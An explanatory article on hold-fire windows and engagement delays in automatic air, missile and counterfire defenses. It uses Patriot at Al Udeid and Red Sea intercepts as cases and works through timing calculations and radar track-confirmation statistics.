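# Engagement delays and hold-fire windows in automatic air and counterfire defenses

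## What is a hold-fire window?

A hold-fire window is a period in which an air, missile or rocket defense could fire at a target but waits, so that a person or another sensor can still reject it. Some of these defenses can fire without a human order, because incoming weapons may arrive within a minute or two of detection, sometimes within seconds, and a crew that has to discuss each one will respond too late. Hold-fire windows are needed because a defense that fires this quickly can also shoot at a friendly jet, an airliner or a false radar echo. Designers build some waits into the software or the launcher, and crews and commanders impose others, sometimes during a war.

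### An engagement from detection to intercept

On the evening of 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that houses the forward headquarters of US forces in the Middle East. Most people had already left, but about 44 American soldiers stayed with two batteries of Patriot, a ground-based system of radar, control cabin and missile launchers. Qatari Patriot crews fought beside them. Three days later Caine (2025), chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the American account in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*. A lieutenant aged 25 or 26 was in charge of the defense from inside a vehicle. Outside, a crew of five turned a key that gave the lieutenant control of the missiles, then waited. They expected to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail. According to *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile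 Attack* (2025), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the region, the Patriot batteries defeated the attack without American or Qatari casualties, though Caine acknowledged reports that something had got through.

Caine did not describe what the computers and operators did in those two minutes, but the order of the steps is public. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defense divides an engagement into a fixed sequence: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, assess. A much older Army handbook, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), gives more detail on how the system itself works. It was written when Patriot was still an anti-aircraft weapon, and the Army has upgraded the system several times since, so it is a better guide to the logic of the steps than to the settings of 2025.

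Patriot's radar steers its beam electronically across an assigned sector instead of rotating its antenna. An echo gives the system a detection, but a single detection is weak evidence of an object, so the software looks again where the object should be a moment later. If echoes keep arriving, it joins them into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and motion. Once the track is stable, the battery reports it to the battalion, where another computer compares it with other batteries' tracks. If two batteries have found the same object, the battalion passes on any information already gathered about its identity.

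Classification then determines what type of object the track represents, and identification determines whether it is friendly or hostile. For aircraft, identification relies on IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In the 1987 software, a valid reply in Mode 4, the secure military mode, immediately made the track a "true friend". Without such a reply, the computer added and subtracted points for the aircraft's speed, its position, its use of a safe-passage corridor and any jamming it emitted, with separate sets of weights for peacetime, rising alert and war. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly transponder can fail or carry the wrong code. Even so, the Army's 2020 criteria let a commander treat a missing code as one sign of a hostile aircraft.

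Identification probably took almost no time at Al Udeid. A ballistic missile has a distinct flight path, and the U.S. Army generally treats anything on such a path as hostile. Once the system had labelled a track a ballistic missile, nobody had to ask whose it was. Skipping that question saves seconds but removes a safeguard if the label is wrong.

To assign a weapon, the computer works out which defended place the threat could reach and how soon, then subtracts the time an interceptor would need to reach the threat. The result is the time left until the latest launch. At zero, an interceptor launched immediately would just reach the threat at the edge of the defended area. Below zero, the threat may get there first. The computer picks a launcher and, in the 1987 design, makes one last IFF query. A Mode 4 reply cancels the shot. If the IFF equipment is out of order, the system continues without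 the query.

After launch, the radar guides the interceptor until it hits or misses, and the system assesses the result. If there is time, the crew can wait for that assessment before firing again if needed. Otherwise, the crew may fire two interceptors almost together, which uses up missiles faster.

In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides from MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) estimates that detection takes about 20 seconds, verifying and identifying the target takes the crew 10 to 60, and preparing the launcher takes another 20. The total is 50 to 100 seconds before the interceptor flies, and the variation comes entirely from the crew's check of the target, the only step given as a range. These are an outsider's estimates, so they can be compared only roughly with Caine's 120 seconds.

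### Spurious and misclassified tracks

A wrong target on the screen can be a spurious track or a misclassified one. A spurious track forms when the software combines signals from noise, clutter, interference or deliberate deception as if they came from one object, though no such object exists. A misclassified track follows a real object, but the system or crew has given it the wrong type or allegiance, for example by labelling a returning fighter as an incoming missile. A decoy mistaken for a warhead on radar is also misclassified, because the decoy is a real object.

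Random noise seldom keeps producing echoes along a believable flight path, so waiting for a few more looks by the same radar, or a single look by a radar somewhere else, will usually reveal a spurious track. Patriot operators in 1987 could also call up the raw radar return for a doubtful track and drop the track as clutter if the return showed a mass of traces. If the object was real and still inside the search sector, the radar would probably find it again, though with a delay of some seconds. Steady interference and deception are harder to deal with because they can persist from one look to the next, so a second sensor helps more than extra time.

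More radar looks don't help a misclassified fighter. Because the aircraft is real, each new echo makes the track firmer and may make the crew more confident in the wrong label. To correct it, they need other evidence, such as an IFF reply, a known flight route, a turn that no ballistic missile could make, or a report from a unit that can see the aircraft. Getting this evidence also takes time. When a Patriot battalion in 1987 asked one of its batteries for an IFF check, the software allowed four seconds before reporting the check incomplete. A delay gives a misclassified aircraft little protection unless someone asks for such evidence during it.

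### What happens when nobody acts

Patriot and several other defenses have two firing modes. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) distinguishes them by what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The computer detects, tracks and ranks targets in both modes, but Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, considers the step between them large.

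If the operator is distracted or confused, or the radio link fails, a system in semi-automatic mode does not fire, while one in automatic mode does. Not firing is safe if the track was false but may be fatal if it was real. In automatic mode, the wait gives the operator a chance to veto the launch before a definite deadline. In semi-automatic mode, it lasts until someone approves the launch or the latest launch time passes, after which approval is too late.

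Caine did not say which mode the crews at Al Udeid used. Hawley thinks ballistic-missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in each step, and that they need more automation than Patriot's semi-automatic mode provides. So the crews more likely used automatic mode that evening.

### Four kinds of wait

People use "delay" for several things that differ in who controls them and in what they can catch.

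The **confirmation delay** comes before the system has a target. The radar has detections, but the software has not yet confirmed a track, and Patriot does not begin identification until the track is stable. This delay is not strictly a hold-fire window, because the system could not yet fire. Requiring a few extra radar looks before confirmation still uses up seconds of the threat's approach, as a hold-fire window does, and protects mostly against spurious tracks.

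A **veto countdown** starts when the system has a target it would fire at. The track stays on the operator's display for a set time, and the system may launch if nobody objects. Patriot's 1987 software let crews set this time from 0 to 30 seconds. The countdown delays a launch only if it is still running when the system is otherwise ready to fire. If it ends while the threat is still too far away for a good shot, it adds no delay.

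A **gate** is a hardware or software block on the launcher that prevents firing until someone opens it. The key at Al Udeid worked as a gate. The crew turned it before the attack, so it used none of the 120 seconds, but nobody could use it to reject a particular track. A gate on the whole launcher stops shots at real and false targets alike, whereas a software gate can cover as little as one track or one block of airspace. If the system is in automatic mode, opening the gate can amount to an order to fire, as a Patriot unit discovered in 2003.

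The last kind is a **wait for permission** from higher command. Under what the U.S. Army calls centralized control, a battery must request authority for each engagement. Headquarters may know about flight routes and friendly aircraft that the battery does not, so this wait can correct a misidentification that the battery could not correct by watching its own screen for longer. Under decentralized control, headquarters monitors engagements and intervenes only in exceptional cases, so the battery is more likely to engage a hostile track as soon as it comes within range. The 2020 manual generally exempts Avenger, a short-range air-defense system, and C-RAM, the Army's defense against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, from requesting permission because their engagements cannot wait for an answer. It delegates those decisions to the lowest level that the rules allow.

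An engagement can pass through all four of these waits. Adding five seconds to a countdown may make little difference if the request to headquarters already takes thirty seconds, and shortening the countdown will not let a battery fire while its gate is still shut.

### The orders that stop or permit fire

American forces control fire with a fixed set of terms that are easy to confuse. The definitions below come from the U.S. Army's 2020 manual, which takes most of them from joint doctrine, the rules common to all the U.S. services. The first three are orders given during an engagement, and the other three are standing statuses that a commander declares for an area and a period.

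| Term | Meaning | Interceptors already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Emergency order to stop firing, mainly to protect friendly or neutral aircraft | Crews must keep them from intercepting, if technically possible |
| Cease fire (cease engagement) | Stop the firing sequence against one target; tracking may continue | Continue to intercept |
| Engage hold | Blocks automatic fire at one target; Patriot and THAAD (a longer-range missile defense) only | Continue to intercept |
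| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defense or on the order of proper higher authority | Status governs new shots |
| Weapons tight | Fire only at targets identified as hostile; the normal status | Status governs new shots |
| Weapons free | Fire at any target not positively identified as friendly | Status governs new shots |

Only the order "hold fire" affects interceptors already in flight. It is an emergency stop, whereas a hold-fire window is a wait before the shot. The order "cease fire" is normally used to keep two units from firing missiles at the same target.

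Hold fire covers missiles in flight, so a crew can sometimes cancel an engagement after launch. Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight. A crew that recognizes its mistake quickly enough therefore loses a missile but spares the aircraft. Guns don't allow this, because a crew can't stop rounds it has already fired.

The three statuses determine what happens to a track that nobody has identified. In Patriot's 1987 logic, the computer could fire automatically at an unknown track under weapons free, only at hostile tracks under weapons tight, and at none under weapons hold. A wait that brings no IFF reply and no word from headquarters can therefore end in a launch under one status and continued holding under another. Lengthening the window does not by itself determine which of these happens.

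### Why a few seconds matter

A wrong shot can kill friends or civilians, and it can start a war if the aircraft belongs to a neutral country. In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three British and American airmen. A late shot can lose the ship or the town. Bertuccelli compared fewer than ten deaths for a friendly aircraft shot down with perhaps thousands for a missile let through. That is a fair reason to lean toward firing at ballistic missiles, but an airliner carries hundreds of people, and his comparison leaves out the risk of starting a war. A defender may have only seconds to fire. On 30 January 2024, a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for close defense, destroyed it, a defense official confirmed to Navy Times (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*,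 2024). CENTCOM (2024) reported no injuries or damage. If the missile flew at about 1,100 kilometers an hour, the speed that Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives for such Houthi cruise missiles, it was five or six seconds from the hull and would have struck before the end of a ten-second countdown begun at that distance. The official would not say why the ship's longer-range missiles had not stopped it sooner, so the close call cannot be attributed to a deliberate wait.

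## How many seconds do missiles leave for waiting?

The missile that USS Gravely's Phalanx destroyed was five or six seconds from the ship. A ship that detects the same kind of missile as soon as it comes over the horizon has about a minute and a half before impact. Tracking, reaction and the interceptor's flight use part of that time, and the longest possible hold-fire window is whatever remains. A short calculation gives a fair estimate of that window for a single missile on a straight course at a steady speed.

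### From the horizon to the latest launch

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. From an antenna at height h, the line of sight touches the sea at some distance d. That line, the Earth's radius r and the line from the Earth's center to the antenna form a right triangle, so d² + r² = (r + h)². Because h is tiny compared with r, d is very nearly √(2rh). The lower atmosphere normally bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one. With h in meters, d then comes to 4.12√h kilometers. The same reasoning applies from the missile's side, and the two distances add up:

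radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√h_radar + √h_target)

An antenna 20 meters above the water has a radar horizon of 18.4 km, and a missile flying at 5 meters adds 9.2 km, so the missile comes into view at 27.6 km.

That is a best case. In the textbook chapter *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman warn that the multiplier depends on location and conditions, and that reflections from the sea surface can cancel a missile's echo at some distances. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) put the horizon for sea-skimming missiles at perhaps 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) in *Integrated Ship Defense*. They worked at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped design the US Navy's automated self-defense system for carriers and amphibious ships. Crews don't always know which figure applies on a given day. According to an article published by CIMSEC, a forum for naval analysis, American warships in the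 Red Sea fought without accounting for environmental data that affected their air-defense engagements.

The latest launch time follows from two flights that must end at the same point. Let D be the distance at which the radar detects the threat and R the closest distance at which the defender will accept an intercept. The threat flies from D to R at speed v_t, and the interceptor flies from the ship out to R at speed v_m. Counting from the moment of detection,

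latest launch time = (D − R)/v_t − R/v_m

Subtracting the time for tracking and reaction gives the longest hold.

Suppose the defender wants to intercept no closer than 2 km, needs 10 seconds for tracking and reaction, and has an interceptor that averages 700 meters per second. The interceptor takes about 3 seconds to fly 2 km, so reaction and interceptor flight together take about 13 seconds. A subsonic missile at 300 meters per second, about the speed Tollast gives for Houthi cruise missiles, takes 85 seconds to fly from detection at 27.6 km to 2 km, so the crew can hold fire for about 72 seconds. A supersonic missile at 850 meters per second covers the same distance in 30 seconds, which leaves about 17. The supersonic missile flies less than three times as fast but leaves less than a quarter of the hold time, because the same 13 seconds are subtracted from a much shorter flight.

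Errors in D can change the hold time considerably. If the radar detects the missile at 20 km instead of 27.6 km, the crew loses 25 seconds against the subsonic missile and 9 seconds against the supersonic one, which halves the supersonic hold.

R is partly a choice. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes a CNN report that American destroyers had intercepted earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more. Moving R from 2 km to eight miles (12.9 km) cuts the subsonic hold in the example from 73 seconds to 21. The 700-meter-per-second interceptor could not reach the supersonic missile at that distance in time, even with no hold. A captain who insists on distant intercepts therefore gives up most of the time in which someone could reject a false track. There are good reasons to insist, since debris from a missile broken up close to the ship may still hit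 it, and a miss farther out leaves time to try again.

More recent fighting has added successful intercepts to the record but little information about timing. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down four anti-ship cruise missiles and twelve drones during the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Her crew evidently finished those engagements in time, but the number of kills doesn't show how many seconds they had left.

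### Keeping time for a second shot

A crew that wants to see the result of its first shot before firing again has to launch earlier. Against the supersonic missile, the second interceptor must leave when the threat is 4.4 km away to meet it at 2 km. If the crew needs 3 seconds to assess the first shot, the first interceptor must reach the threat 3 seconds before the second launch, when the threat is 7.0 km away. The interceptor takes 10 seconds to fly that far, so the first launch must come 13 seconds before the second, which cuts the hold from 17 seconds to 4.

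To leave time for a second shot, the first intercept must happen at R₁ = R(1 + v_t/v_m) + a·v_t, where a is the assessment time. Allowing for that shot shortens the available wait by a + R₁/v_m seconds. Against the subsonic missile, the first intercept can happen at 3.8 km, which shortens the wait by about 8 seconds and leaves 64 of the 73.

| Seconds | Threat at 300 m/s | Threat at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
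| Threat flies from 27.6 km to 2 km | 85.5 | 30.2 |
| Interceptor flies out to 2 km | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Tracking and reaction | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| **Longest hold, one shot** | **72.6** | **17.3** |
| First interceptor's flight and 3 s assessment | −8.4 | −13.0 |
| **Longest hold, second shot kept** | **64.2** | **4.3** |

Waiting therefore reduces the number of possible shots in steps. In this example, the crew can wait up to 4 seconds against a supersonic missile and still have time for two shots. After 4 seconds they have time for only one, and after 17 seconds for none. In practice, nobody aboard knows D or v_t exactly, so a careful crew would stop waiting well before either limit.

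Prengaman and colleagues give a formula for calculating how much protection a lost shot would have added. If each shot stops the threat with probability p, and the shots succeed or fail independently, then M shots stop it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is 0.8, in the middle of their example range, one shot lets through 20 percent of threats, two let through 4 percent and three 0.8 percent. They conclude that a ship typically needs to be able to engage each threat three times, with the same weapon or different ones. However, the shots may not be independent, since jamming that defeats the first interceptor may well defeat the second. When that happens, a crew loses less protection by waiting than the formula suggests.

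Adding a third shot, with an assessment before it, would still leave about 52 seconds of hold against the subsonic missile. There is no time for a third assessed shot against the supersonic missile, because the first interceptor would have to launch before the missile came over the horizon. The ship instead has to fire interceptors close together without waiting for results, or rely on decoys and guns for the remaining attempts.

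Guns have less time. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes an upgraded Phalanx that ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 meters and engages at about 3,600 meters. A subsonic missile covers the distance between those ranges in 18 seconds and a supersonic one in 6.5, at which point the supersonic missile is 4 seconds from the ship. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy's weapons center at Dahlgren, says such guns are made to respond automatically, faster than humans can react.

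The calculations so far are for one missile. Boord and Hoffman consider the defender's timeline hardest to meet when several missiles arrive at once from different directions, because a launcher usually fires interceptors one at a time. In their examples, the second interceptor leaves 5 seconds after the first. At that spacing, the fourth leaves 15 seconds after the first, so a crew that wants one shot at each of four supersonic missiles arriving together can hold fire for about 2 seconds instead of 17.

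Prengaman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about people. The supersonic missile in their example covers half a nautical mile per second and arrives 20 seconds after crossing the horizon, while a manual decision typically takes 15. With the interceptor and the 2 km limit used above, the launch has to come within 15 seconds of detection. A typical manual decision would use all of that time and leave none for tracking, so they consider an automatic mode necessary. They warn just as plainly that the system may engage a spurious or friendly track with little or no time for anyone to step in.

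### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile flies high enough that the Earth's curvature hardly hides it from radar. Ignoring air resistance, a missile on the most efficient arc climbs to a quarter of its range, so one fired 300 km peaks at about 75 km. The horizon formula gives a line of sight of more than 1,100 km to an object at that height. How soon the defender detects the missile depends on the radar's power and where the radar is pointed.

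*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) lists the Khalij Fars, an Iranian anti-ship ballistic missile, with a range of 300 km and an average speed of about 1 km per second. It takes almost five minutes from launch to impact, three times as long as the subsonic sea-skimmer takes to arrive from the horizon, although the sea-skimmer flies at less than a third of the speed.

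Crews in the Red Sea describe much shorter times. In a February 2024 CBS *60 Minutes* report, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of CENTCOM, said Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles fly at about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour. Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason said he could see them one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. In Nieberg (2024), *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney said his crew had between 9 and 20 seconds "from start to finish" to work out whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and to make sure nobody was on the open deck.

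Smith's two figures differ by a factor of at least four, and he did not explain the difference. Part of it is the interceptor's flight time. Some is probably the time needed to find out where the missile is heading, since a radar has to follow the arc before it can predict the point of impact. Robertson recalled days when the Houthis launched something and nothing reached the Red Sea. A captain who fired at every launch would waste interceptors, so he in effect waits during the first part of the missile's flight. The total warning time for a ballistic missile is therefore a poor guide to how long a person has to think.

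The latest-launch formula also works here if we treat the final descent as a straight line at constant speed. Jones and colleagues list a detection range of 100 km for Patriot, and a speed of about 1.4 km per second and a range of 20 km for its PAC-3 interceptor. If the missile flies at Cooper's 3,000 miles an hour, the intercept must happen at least 10 km away, and tracking and reaction again take 10 seconds, the crew could hold fire for about 50 seconds.

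To leave 3 seconds for assessment before a second shot, the first interceptor would have to meet the missile almost 24 km away, beyond its listed range of 20 km. If the crew accepts a last intercept at 8 km, the first intercept falls just inside that range and the crew can hold fire for 36 seconds. Otherwise, they have to fire two interceptors together. Firing together rules out assessment between shots anyway, so they can use most of the 50 seconds to check the track.

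At Al Udeid in June 2025, the Patriot crews expected about 120 seconds. If that meant the time from detection to impact, the latest possible launch, with the same interceptor and 10 km limit, was about 105 seconds after detection. Bertuccelli estimates that everything before launch takes 50 to 100 seconds, which would have left a quick crew almost a minute to spare and a slow one about 5 seconds. The crews also had many missiles to deal with, and a lieutenant watching that many tracks can't give each one a full minute. *Joint Chiefs chair spotlights 44 heroes who defended US base* (Phillips, 2025) reports that Caine believed it was the largest single Patriot engagement in American military history.

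### Hypersonic weapons

Many ballistic missiles exceed five times the speed of sound, but "hypersonic" usually refers to weapons that also maneuver at such speeds inside the atmosphere. The Chinese DF-17, which releases a glider, is one such weapon. Jones and colleagues put its average speed at 3.4 km per second, ten times the speed of sound at sea level.

A glider flies lower than a ballistic missile of the same range but far higher than a sea-skimmer. At an altitude of 30 km, for example, it would be above the horizon of a ship's radar from more than 700 km away, but the radar can't detect it at that distance. Jones and colleagues list a range of 310 km for the SPY-1, the main radar on most American destroyers, and the DF-17 covers that distance in 90 seconds. The DF-17 therefore leaves almost the same time between detection and impact as the subsonic cruise missile, although it flies eleven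 times as fast.

The defender can spend only part of that time waiting. Suppose the ship fires an SM-2, a standard Navy interceptor, to intercept the glider at least 20 km away. At the speed Jones and colleagues give for the SM-2, 1.2 km per second, it needs 17 seconds to get there, during which the glider covers 57 km. If tracking and reaction take another 10 seconds, the ship can hold fire for at most about 58 seconds. These figures cover only timing and don't show that an SM-2 could hit such a weapon.

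Late detection shortens that time by 3 seconds for every 10 km of lost detection range. If the radar detects the glider at 150 km, the hold falls to 11 seconds, and at about 112 km no time is left for one. Even detection at the full 310 km leaves no time to assess the first shot before firing a second, because the first interceptor would have to launch about 18 seconds before the crew was ready to fire it.

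A maneuvering glider leaves even less time to wait. The formula assumes that the defender knows where the two paths will cross. If the glider turns after the interceptor launches, the interceptor has to fly to a new meeting point, and 10 km of extra path adds 8 seconds to its flight. A crew can avoid some of this delay by launching early and correcting in flight, or by waiting until the glider has fewer turns left. Waiting resembles a hold-fire window, but the crew would use the time to predict the glider's path and might learn nothing new about whose it is.

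### How one study divided the time

Jones and colleagues, four master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School, wanted to know how much of an engagement a computer would have to take over as threats got faster. They split the engagement sequence, which the military calls the kill chain, into 17 steps. They then took the time a threat needed to arrive and divided it among those steps. They simulated each case 1,000 times, varying the length of each step by up to 10 percent either way.

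The slowest threat was a Chinese WZ-8 drone, which a long-range warning radar would detect 58.65 minutes before arrival. Divided equally among the steps, that time gave people 3.45 minutes for each, and they finished in time in every run. The fastest threat was a DF-17 missile detected by a SPY-1 radar, which left 1.51 minutes, or about 5 seconds per step. A fully automated system finished in time in 83.5 percent of runs.

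The middle case bears most directly on hold-fire windows. It used the DF-21D, a Chinese anti-ship ballistic missile, with 9.72 minutes to impact. At the speed the students give, the missile would take almost an hour to fly the 12,000 km range they list, so 9.72 minutes corresponds to a flight of about 2,000 km. For this case, they rated each step by the harm an error could do and left more of the dangerous steps to people. In all 1,000 runs, the missile arrived before the defense finished, while the operator was still choosing how to attack it. The students then raised the level of automation on six steps, and the defense finished in time in every run.

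Those six steps included checking whether friendly forces were close to the engagement, prioritizing the target, and giving the order to attack. The students had rated the check for friendly forces as one of the two riskiest steps in the chain and had first assigned it to a person. The simulated defense gained its time by cutting human judgment at the points where a person might have stopped a wrong shot.

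The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody timed a person doing any of the steps. The students divided the drone's flight time of 58.65 minutes equally among 17 steps, which gave people 3.45 minutes for each. Prengaman and colleagues allow 15 seconds for a manual decision, and Smith had no more than that for his. If real operators are that quick, the middle case may need much less automation than the study found. The students' finding that automation had to save about 97 percent of the human time to succeed against the DF-17 mostly reflects the ratio between the two flight times they chose, since 1.51 minutes is 2.6 percent of 58.65. Their finding that the "observe" phase has the greatest effect on the total likewise mostly reflects the equal division of time, since that phase contains seven of the 17 steps.

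The model also assumes perfect detection and a certain kill, so 83.5 percent is the share of runs that finished in time, not the chance of shooting down a DF-17. It also leaves out the horizon. The students' list of threats gives the Moskit, a Russian supersonic anti-ship missile, a flight time of 4.05 minutes from launch at its full range of 250 km. If the missile approached at 5 meters above the sea, a ship with its antenna 20 meters above the water would first see it 27 seconds before impact. Jones and colleagues recommend collecting real decision times. Until someone does, their study is more useful for identifying which steps compete for time than for estimating how long each one takes.

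### Ways to gain time

Earlier detection adds the most time. Each additional kilometer of detection range adds 3.3 seconds against the subsonic missile, 1.2 against the supersonic one and 0.3 against the DF-17. Boord and Hoffman note that making a radar four times as high can double its horizon for low-flying missiles. Only the antenna's share of the distance exactly doubles, so raising the 20-meter antenna to 80 meters moves the horizon from 27.6 km to 46 km. That adds 61 seconds against the subsonic missile and 22 against the supersonic one. Few ships could carry a mast that tall, but an aircraft can carry a radar much higher. From 3,000 meters, the line of sight to the same sea-skimmer is about 235 km, which adds up to four minutes even against the supersonic missile. The gain is smaller if the airborne radar can't distinguish the missile from the waves at that distance, or if the enemy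 launches from closer in.

Osborn reports in *Ocean Warrior Defenses* that the commander of a US Navy carrier strike group in the Red Sea in 2024 valued fighters as airborne sensors that helped warships track incoming missiles and drones. A ship can use an aircraft's report to check a track even if its interceptors can't reach beyond the horizon. In the supersonic example, the ship fires its only shot, or the last of two, when the missile is 4.4 km away, so all the extra warning time adds to how long it can hold fire.

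A more sensitive radar on the ship helps only against threats already above the horizon. Osborn, in *How a U.S. Navy Flight IIA Destroyer Destroyed an Iranian Ship*, reports the developers' claim that the new SPY-6 radar detects objects at twice the distance of existing radars. If it could detect the DF-17 at twice the SPY-1's 310 km, it would add 90 seconds. Against a missile flying at 5 meters, the detection range would stay at 27.6 km, although the radar might form a track sooner once the missile appeared.

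A faster interceptor saves more time when the defender wants to hit the threat farther away. For a single shot at 2 km, doubling the interceptor's speed from 700 to 1,400 meters per second saves 1.4 seconds. If the defender keeps a second shot in reserve, the doubling lengthens the hold against the supersonic missile from 4 seconds to almost 12, because both interceptors arrive sooner and the first doesn't have to fly as far. In one of Boord and Hoffman's examples, a Mach 1 interceptor takes 76 seconds to meet a Mach 1 missile at 26 km. A Mach 3 interceptor would reach that point in 25 seconds, so it could leave 51 seconds later. If it launched at once, it would hit the missile 13 km farther out. A commander has to choose whether to use those seconds for a longer check or a more distant intercept.

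Lasers remove the flight time, but the beam has to stay on one spot until it has done enough damage. American destroyers increasingly carry a laser called HELIOS, which Osborn describes as able to burn or disable drones. Suppose that a laser needed 5 seconds to stop a supersonic missile. For a single attempt ending when the missile is 2 km away, the crew would have to start 5 seconds earlier, whereas the 700-meter-per-second interceptor needs only 3 seconds of flight, so the laser would shorten the hold by about 2 seconds. With two attempts and the same 3-second assessment between them, the laser would lengthen the hold by about 3 seconds, but the first burn would have to begin when the missile was still 13 km away. Boord and Hoffman warn that the energy a beam can deliver falls steeply with distance, and that fog or rain will probably limit its effect to the shortest ranges.

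## How much does waiting help to reject a false track?

In the earlier example, a crew could hold fire for about 73 seconds against a subsonic missile and 17 against a supersonic one. The time they need to reject a false track depends on how many looks the radar takes and how the software weighs them.

### Counting radar looks

The simplest way to test a new track is to count echoes. A first echo starts a tentative track. At each later look, an echo inside a small search area around the predicted position counts as a hit. Under an M-of-N rule, the software confirms the track when it has at least M hits in N consecutive looks. According to radartutorial.eu's *Track Initiation*, 3 of 5 is typical, and operators don't see a track until the software confirms it. This keeps false tracks off the screen but delays real ones. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*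 (2026) still treats M-of-N as the standard model and uses 3 of 4, confirming a track as soon as it has three hits.

If each look gives a hit with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of confirmation is the sum that MathWorks' *Assessing Performance with the Tracker Operating Characteristic* sets out:

P(confirm) = Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from M to N

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to arrange i hits among N looks. Suppose that after the first echo, each look gives a hit with probability 0.9 if the track is real and 0.1 if it is spurious. Under a 3-of-4 rule, a real track is confirmed if it gets three or four hits. Three hits and a miss can occur in four orders, with a total probability of 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.2916, and four hits have a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The rule therefore confirms about 94.8 percent of real tracks. The same calculation with a hit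 probability of 0.1 shows that it confirms about 0.37 percent of spurious tracks. A 4-of-6 rule confirms about 98.4 percent of real tracks and 0.13 percent of spurious ones.

The 4-of-6 rule passes more real tracks and fewer false ones than the 3-of-4 rule, but it takes longer. Real tracks that pass need an average of 4.4 looks under 4-of-6 and 3.2 under 3-of-4. If the radar looks once a second, the stricter rule adds a little more than a second. If the antenna turns once every four seconds, it adds almost five seconds, which is longer than the crew in the supersonic example can wait and still have time for a second shot.

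Waiting for more looks can also let through more false tracks. The 3-of-5 rule allows a real track two misses instead of one, but it also allows one more look in which noise can produce a third detection. It confirms 0.86 percent of spurious tracks, more than twice as many as 3-of-4.

These percentages apply to a single count, but the same patch of clutter can be counted many times. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026) counts a false confirmation if the estimated probability of a target crosses the threshold at any point in a run of 60 pings (equivalent to 60 looks). Clutter that gives a hit on one look in ten has about a one-in-eight chance of satisfying a running 3-of-4 rule at least once in 60 looks.

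### How common real threats are

The chance that a confirmed track is real also depends on how many spurious candidates the radar picks up. If it picks up 1,000 real and 1,000 spurious candidates, the 3-of-4 rule confirms about 948 real tracks and 4 spurious ones, so over 99 percent of confirmed tracks are real.

Now suppose that spurious candidates outnumber real ones 999 to 1. Out of a million candidates, 1,000 are real, and the rule confirms 948 of them. It also confirms about 3,700 of the 999,000 spurious ones. A confirmed track is then only about 20 percent likely to be real, although the radar and the rule are the same as before. A 4-of-6 rule confirms about 984 real candidates and 1,270 spurious ones, which raises the chance to about 44 percent.

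Bayes' rule is easier to apply one look at a time using odds. A hit is nine times as likely from a real track as from a spurious one, so each hit multiplies the odds that the track is real by nine, and each miss divides them by nine. A 3-of-4 rule confirms both a track with three hits and a miss and one with four hits. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, the first track is only 7.5 percent likely to be real, while the second is 87 percent likely.

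Orguner points out in *Target Tracking*, a lecture from Middle East Technical University in Ankara, that an M-of-N rule also doesn't account for a track's quality as long as the echoes fall inside the search area. An echo exactly where the software predicted it counts the same as one at the edge of that area.

### Weighing each look

The software can instead multiply together the likelihood ratios from every look so far. Wald published this method, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The product is how many times likelier the observations so far would be from a real track than from a spurious one. After each look, the software confirms the track if the product has reached an upper limit, drops it if the product has fallen to a lower limit, and otherwise looks again.

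The designer sets the limits by choosing how many errors to tolerate. In Orguner's version, which uses logarithms of the same quantities,

upper limit = (1 − P_miss) / P_false

lower limit = P_miss / (1 − P_false)

where P_miss is the acceptable chance of dropping a real track and P_false the acceptable chance of confirming a spurious one. If both are 1 percent, the limits are 99 and 1/99. In a working tracker, an echo raises the ratio more if it falls close to the predicted point, and more still if false alarms are rare in that part of the sky.

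The MIT course notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give exact error rates when each look multiplies or divides the ratio by the same number, as it does here. Suppose the software confirms a track once it has three more hits than misses and drops it once it has two more misses than hits. The upper limit B is then 9³ = 729 and the lower limit A is 1/81. The chance of confirming a false track is (1 − A)/(B − A), or 0.14 percent. The chance of dropping a real one is A(B − 1)/(B − A), or 1.2 percent.

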